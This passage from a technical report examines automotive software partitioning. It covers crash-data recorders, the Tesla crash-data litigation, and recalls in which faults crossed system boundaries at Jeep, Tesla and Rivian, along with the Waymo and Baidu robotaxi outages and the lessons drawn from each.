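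The best place for the event recorder is between the safety-critical and non-safety-critical systems. It should receive data from the safety-critical side and have a second connection through which investigators can read records but not change them or reach the driving network. Placing the recorder on the non-safety-critical side would leave it more exposed to an intruder in the telematics unit, while placing it on the safety-critical side could give an intruder a way into that side through the investigators' connection.

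Crash recorders are often part of the airbag controller, which already has crash sensors and back-up power. This is practical, but the controller is safety-critical and investigators usually read it through the car's diagnostic port. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the engineering association IEEE warned that outsiders could use this port to copy or delete crash data. It wanted NHTSA to adopt IEEE's own standard, which locks the data with digital keys and includes a lock for the port (IEEE, 2023). The port lock would make tampering harder, but it would also give whoever controls the keys power over the evidence. Owners and investigators therefore need a way to obtain the keys without the carmaker's consent.

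A carmaker could also have the car send a signed fingerprint of the event record to an independent body after every crash. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the journey, but comparing it with the record would show any later change. If the record disappeared, the fingerprint would still prove that it had existed.

Le Lann's device belongs with the safety-critical systems because it can stop the vehicle, and a false stop is a hazard. If the device checked ten transmissions a second and wrongly reported a violation once in a billion checks, it would cause one false stop per 28,000 hours of driving. A million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, would have about 13,000 false stops a year.

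A clock error could cause such a stop. If a vehicle waits 25 milliseconds between transmissions but its clock jumps back by 10 milliseconds during the wait, the device measures only 15 milliseconds and detects a violation that never happened. The device should therefore measure short intervals with its own oscillator. An attacker could also provoke stops by making a vehicle break a rule, without gaining control of its brakes. Le Lann's 2018 paper does not discuss false triggers.

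The gradual stop in Le Lann's design reduces the danger, since a car slowing down with its warning lights on is easier to avoid than one that brakes hard in a motorway lane. Engineers would still have to assign an ASIL to false stops and another to missed ones. Separating the log from the trigger would be sensible, so that only the few lines of code that order a stop need the higher level.

### Two crashes in which the data mattered

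On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was on, the Associated Press (2026) reports. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), confirms that the driver had engaged the software. But the recorded data indicate that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed.

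A log that recorded only "automation on" would have supported the driver's account and omitted the override. An automated-driving recorder should therefore store the driver's inputs as well as the system's status. The investigation is still open, and a pedal reading alone cannot rule out a faulty sensor.

The dispute in Benavides v. Tesla was over data that seemed to be missing. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car automatically uploaded a "snapshot" of crash data to Tesla. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion.

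When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla said it could not find the snapshot. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with the confirmation from Tesla's servers. The hacker had opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the computer on, because automatic processes such as software updates could have overwritten the evidence.

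The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), found that Tesla had the snapshot all along and had failed to produce the data through negligence. The court was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them. It ordered the company to pay the related costs.

Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet (35 metres). 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026) gives the car's speed as roughly 100 kilometres per hour, at which it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending.

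In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data, although the jury also heard criticism of Autopilot's design. Cal Punitives' *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

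A hash chain alone would not have prevented this dispute, because the record was missing, not altered. A locked copy in the car or a receipt held by someone other than Tesla would have helped. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that the snapshot from a similar crash could no longer be recovered. Stronger protection against tampering can therefore leave only the manufacturer able to read the evidence.

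Public access is also limited, because parts of the federal crash records are blacked out. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report on three more deadly US crashes in which one of Tesla's driving systems was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from these records.

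## Failures in service that crossed the boundary

Failures can cross the boundary without an attack, and several have done so accidentally in customers' cars. In the United States, manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, and their filings describe some of these failures.

### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe recall of 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, FCA US, Jeep's manufacturer, sent a software update over the mobile network to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes owners who suddenly lost power while driving and others whose cars would not move. The problems emerged over a weekend, and at least a few dealers did not know the update had caused them.

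| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | FCA US releases the update, and the first reports of problems arrive |
| 14 October | NHTSA tells the company of over 200 complaints, and Transport Canada tells it of 7. The company opens an investigation |
| 16 October | FCA US concludes that the cars have a safety defect |
| 17 October | It files a recall of 24,238 cars |
| 23 October | It tells dealers to stop selling the affected cars |
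| 20 November | It mails interim warnings to owners, with the final repair still in development |

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), FCA US wrote that the update could cause "incomplete communication" between the telematics unit and the hybrid control processor, which WardsAuto describes as the car's central computer. The processor could then reset while the car was moving and cut drive power without warning. By 15 October the company had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault. That is about one record for every 100 recalled cars, though one car may account for several records. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

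In its filing, FCA US left the cause field blank and named the telematics unit's software as the component involved. WardsAuto calls the release an infotainment update, but the company's filing is the better source.

The remedy is equally unclear. FCA US wrote that it had temporarily prevented further losses of power through "an update to the backend policy". It did not explain the phrase, which probably means a change to the servers that control what the telematics units do. NHTSA replied in *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025) that the company had to describe the final repair in an amended report. FCA US still offered no repair in its dealer notice, *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025). It offered none in its November letters to owners either, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, a copy of NHTSA's recall summary.

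### Why separate boxes did not prevent it

The telematics unit and the hybrid control processor are separate ECUs, but they exchanged messages, and the hybrid control processor evidently could not cope when the exchange broke down. The filing does not explain how this led to a reset. Two mechanisms are plausible:

- The processor's software waits for a reply that never arrives. While it waits, it fails to reset its watchdog, and the watchdog restarts the processor. A mechanism meant to protect the car would then have cut its power.
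- The telematics unit sends only part of a message. The processor's software tries to read the missing part, crashes and restarts.

If a truncated or missing telematics message disrupted the hybrid control processor, the failure would cascade from the telematics unit to a part of the car that drives the wheels. A gateway that checked the length of every message could stop a truncated one but could not supply a missing one, so the protection has to be in the receiver. The hybrid control processor should read telematics data at fixed times without waiting for them, reject anything incomplete, and keep operating with default values if nothing valid arrives.

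Engineers can test this by unplugging the telematics unit on a moving test car, then delaying and truncating its messages. They have to repeat the test whenever either ECU gets new software, but it is easy to skip when only the telematics unit is updated, because the software that drives the car has not changed.

*Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025), a service bulletin from May, describes an earlier update to these cars' telematics unit that enabled a cabin ventilation feature. Nothing connects that update with the October fault, but each such feature gives the unit another function that involves exchanging messages with the rest of the car.

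The Wrangler is not an automated vehicle, so a driver was there to steer it off the road. A driverless car that lost drive power could steer itself off the road if its driving computer, steering and brakes kept working. If the driving computer reset whenever the telematics unit stopped sending messages, the car would need a fallback that worked without that unit, because otherwise the same missing message could stop both the computer and the fallback.

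### A worn memory chip in Tesla's touchscreen computer

In January 2021, Tesla recalled 134,951 Model S and Model X cars built between 2012 and early 2018. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* (2021), describes an 8-gigabyte memory chip in the computer behind the central touchscreen. The chip was good for 3,000 cycles of writing and erasing. In the ideal case, that allows:

8 GB × 3,000 = 24,000 GB

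If the software wrote 10 gigabytes a day, the chip would last 2,400 days, or about six and a half years. Once the chip wore out, the touchscreen software could fail, and the driver could lose the rear-view image, the defroster settings and the exterior turn-signal lighting.

These functions failed because ordinary use wore out a part they shared with the touchscreen. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it counted 12,523 replacements of the touchscreen computer, 7,777 of them under warranty. The total is equivalent to about 9% of the recalled cars, although some replacements may have had other causes. NHTSA listed no crashes.

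Before the recall, Tesla had changed the software so that the other functions no longer depended on the chip. After the chip wore out, the turn signals and their chimes would keep working and the camera image would stay on the screen. From the next drive, the car would automatically set the cabin to 22 °C and clear the windscreen. Most drivers would get a warning one to six months before the chip wore out. By 22 January 2021, 88% of the affected US cars had these updates.

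Tesla told NHTSA that the wear was neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk, and said it was recalling the cars to end the investigation. Its argument is reasonable for the rear-view image, since a driver who sees a blank screen can turn and look. It is weaker for the turn signals, because other road users cannot know that a signal is missing. The software changes also show that Tesla could have avoided the dependence without a second chip.

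Tesla also offered a 64-gigabyte replacement. By January 2026 it had repaired 117,716 of the cars, or 87%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026).

### A wrong build sent to Rivian's cars

On 13 November 2023, the electric-car maker Rivian released an update that disabled the infotainment system in its R1T pickups and R1S SUVs. Green Car Reports wrote that the screens went blank and the fault affected some information in the instrument display, but the vehicles could still drive. The separation between infotainment and driving functions had therefore largely worked.

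Rivian had to recall the vehicles because drivers operate the defroster through the infotainment system, so a screen failure could leave them without it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), Rivian told NHTSA that the defroster might have been unavailable while driving, which could reduce visibility. A hazard analysis has to assess borderline functions like this one separately from the screen they appear on. A physical button, or a defroster that switches itself on when the screen fails, would have avoided the recall.

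Rivian noticed the problem within two hours and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. The company released a corrected version on 15 November, and all the vehicles had it by 19 November. Rivian was not aware of any accidents or injuries.

Rivian gave no cause in the filing. Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* reports that the company's vice president of software engineering, Wassim Bensaid, had already explained on Reddit that someone had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. The correct build had gone through several rounds of testing, but testing cannot help if the company then distributes a different build. The release system itself should therefore reject any file that differs from the tested one.

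### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the confirmation requests arrived faster than its staff could answer them.

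A queue like this can grow quickly after a small increase in demand. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an employee.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It also reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes in situations that qualify as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In over 96% of these cases the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

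Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars. SFCTA also reports 63 retrievals. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

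Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble. This criticism of the operator is fair, but the cars' design also contributed, because a car that may wait at a junction for an answer depends on the answer arriving promptly.

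Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. In a larger disaster, a network failure might prevent a car from sending its request at all.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. Neither measure removes the dependence on remote staff, but both reduce the chance of overloading them. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may clear one to move while another is still blocking it.

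### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

A more dangerous failure followed on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and a police statement blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cars stopped where they were, some in the fast lane, instead of pulling over. Other vehicles hit some of them, though nobody reported injuries.

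*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. After about half an hour, the passenger received an automated message in the car about a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once.

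*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that the lost connection made the cars stop in their lanes. That explanation fits the message in the car, but Baidu has not confirmed it. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (金融科技日报, 2026) noted in early September that the company had still not published the cause or its corrective work. A faulty server command or a software error shared by every car would also explain why the cars stopped together.

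Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and barring companies from adding cars to their fleets. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisation resumed in July. In August, Wuhan residents found they could book Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts.

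A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected cause. It would require the automated driving system to control the car appropriately by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement resembles Le Lann's rule that safety-critical functions may not rely on the cloud or a control centre.

### Four routes across the boundary

The cases differ in what connected the failed part to the part that suffered, and therefore in what would have stopped the failure.

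| Route | Case | Measure that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware | Tesla's memory chip | Separate storage for the turn signals, defroster and camera, or safe defaults when the shared chip fails |
| Dependence on a message | Jeep's hybrid control processor | A receiver that never waits for the telematics unit and rejects incomplete messages |
| Common update | Rivian's wrong build | A release system that accepts only the tested file, and a trial on a few cars first |
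| Dependence on an outside service | Waymo's remote assistance, and probably Baidu's servers | An onboard way to clear the junction or leave the lane without outside help |

The Jeep fault spread by two routes. The update introduced it into thousands of cars, and messages then carried it from the telematics unit to the hybrid control processor. A better receiver or a more careful release could have limited the harm.

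A trial release is effective even against fairly rare faults. Suppose 1% of the cars that install a faulty update soon show a failure, and the company first sends it to 500 cars. It can expect five failures, and the probability of seeing none is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

In a fleet as large as the one in the Jeep recall, the fault would then have reached only about 2% of the cars. The company has to collect failure reports automatically and wait long enough for the failures to appear. FCA US opened its investigation four days after the release, on the same day two governments contacted it about complaints.

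An update can also defeat redundancy inside one car. If a main computer and its fallback both install a faulty version on the same night, they may fail together, even if they have separate batteries and chips. A carmaker should therefore update one, check that it works over some weeks of driving, and only then update the other.

### Loss of service and loss of safety

A blank infotainment screen or a cancelled taxi ride is a loss of service. It becomes a loss of safety when it makes injury more likely, which depends on where the car is and what it does next.

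If a Wrangler loses drive power at 110 kilometres per hour on a level motorway and drag slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second, it rolls for about a minute and covers more than 900 metres. That is usually enough to reach the hard shoulder. But a car pulling out in front of a lorry does not have that margin, so a loss of drive power still justifies a safety recall.

Baidu's cars stopped in the fast lane, which exposed their passengers and everyone behind them to a collision. If they had pulled into an emergency lane, the failure would mostly have inconvenienced their passengers. A car that has lost its connection but still has working sensors, steering and brakes should be able to leave the lane, so it should stop there only when a fault makes moving more dangerous than standing still.

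Waymo's cars mostly kept their own passengers safe by waiting, but the waiting endangered people elsewhere, such as the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A hazard analysis that considers one vehicle at a time can easily overlook this danger. One robotaxi waiting at a junction may warrant no ASIL, but a hundred waiting at once can close the roads that an ambulance needs. Operators therefore need a limit on how many cars may wait for help at the same time, and a rule for taking the others off the road before the number waiting reaches that limit.

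### How far recall evidence goes

Recalls cannot be used to calculate the share of failures that a partition contains, because contained failures rarely appear in them. If a music player crashes 10,000 times across a fleet and disturbs the brakes once, only that one case is likely to lead to a recall. Rivian's nearly contained failure entered the database only because of the defroster.

Recall counts can also include cars that have not failed. FCA US estimated that all 24,238 recalled Wranglers had the defect, but it had records of possible failures for only about 1% of that number. The 9% for Tesla is the share of cars with a replaced computer, and does not measure how many drivers lost their turn signals on the road.

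The absence of known crashes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of FCA US's 235 records described a separate loss of power while driving, and none led to a crash, the crash risk could still be as high as about 1 in 80 per failure, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for Tesla's 12,523 replacements gives about 1 in 4,200. Both figures assume that the manufacturer or NHTSA would have connected a crash with the fault, which is doubtful when a car loses its turn signals and then collides with another car at a junction.

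There is also no comparison group. To measure what partitioning achieves, researchers would need similar cars with and without it, driven in similar conditions. Not every loss of drive power is a failure of partitioning, either. In September 2025, FCA US recalled plug-in hybrid Jeep Grand Cherokees that, like the Wranglers, could lose drive power, but *Recall 25V576000* attributes this to a software error within the hybrid control processor. No failure crossed a boundary, so a better partition would not have helped. NHTSA (2026) puts that recall at 91,787 cars, nearly four times as many as the Wrangler recall, though two recalls by one manufacturer cannot establish which cause is more common.

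The 829 Waymo robotaxis averaged 1.9 long stops each during the power cut, but without figures from ordinary days, nobody outside the company can tell how many of those stops the power cut caused. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to release the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later but still treats its regular data on stoppages as confidential.

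Manufacturers' brief descriptions limit what engineers at other companies can learn. FCA US and Rivian both omitted the cause from their filings, and Baidu has published none. To avoid the Jeep fault, an engineer at another carmaker would need to know what the hybrid control processor was waiting for, or which message it could not read. NHTSA could require that detail for any recall in which a fault in one ECU disables another, and ask which tests of the connection the manufacturer ran before release.
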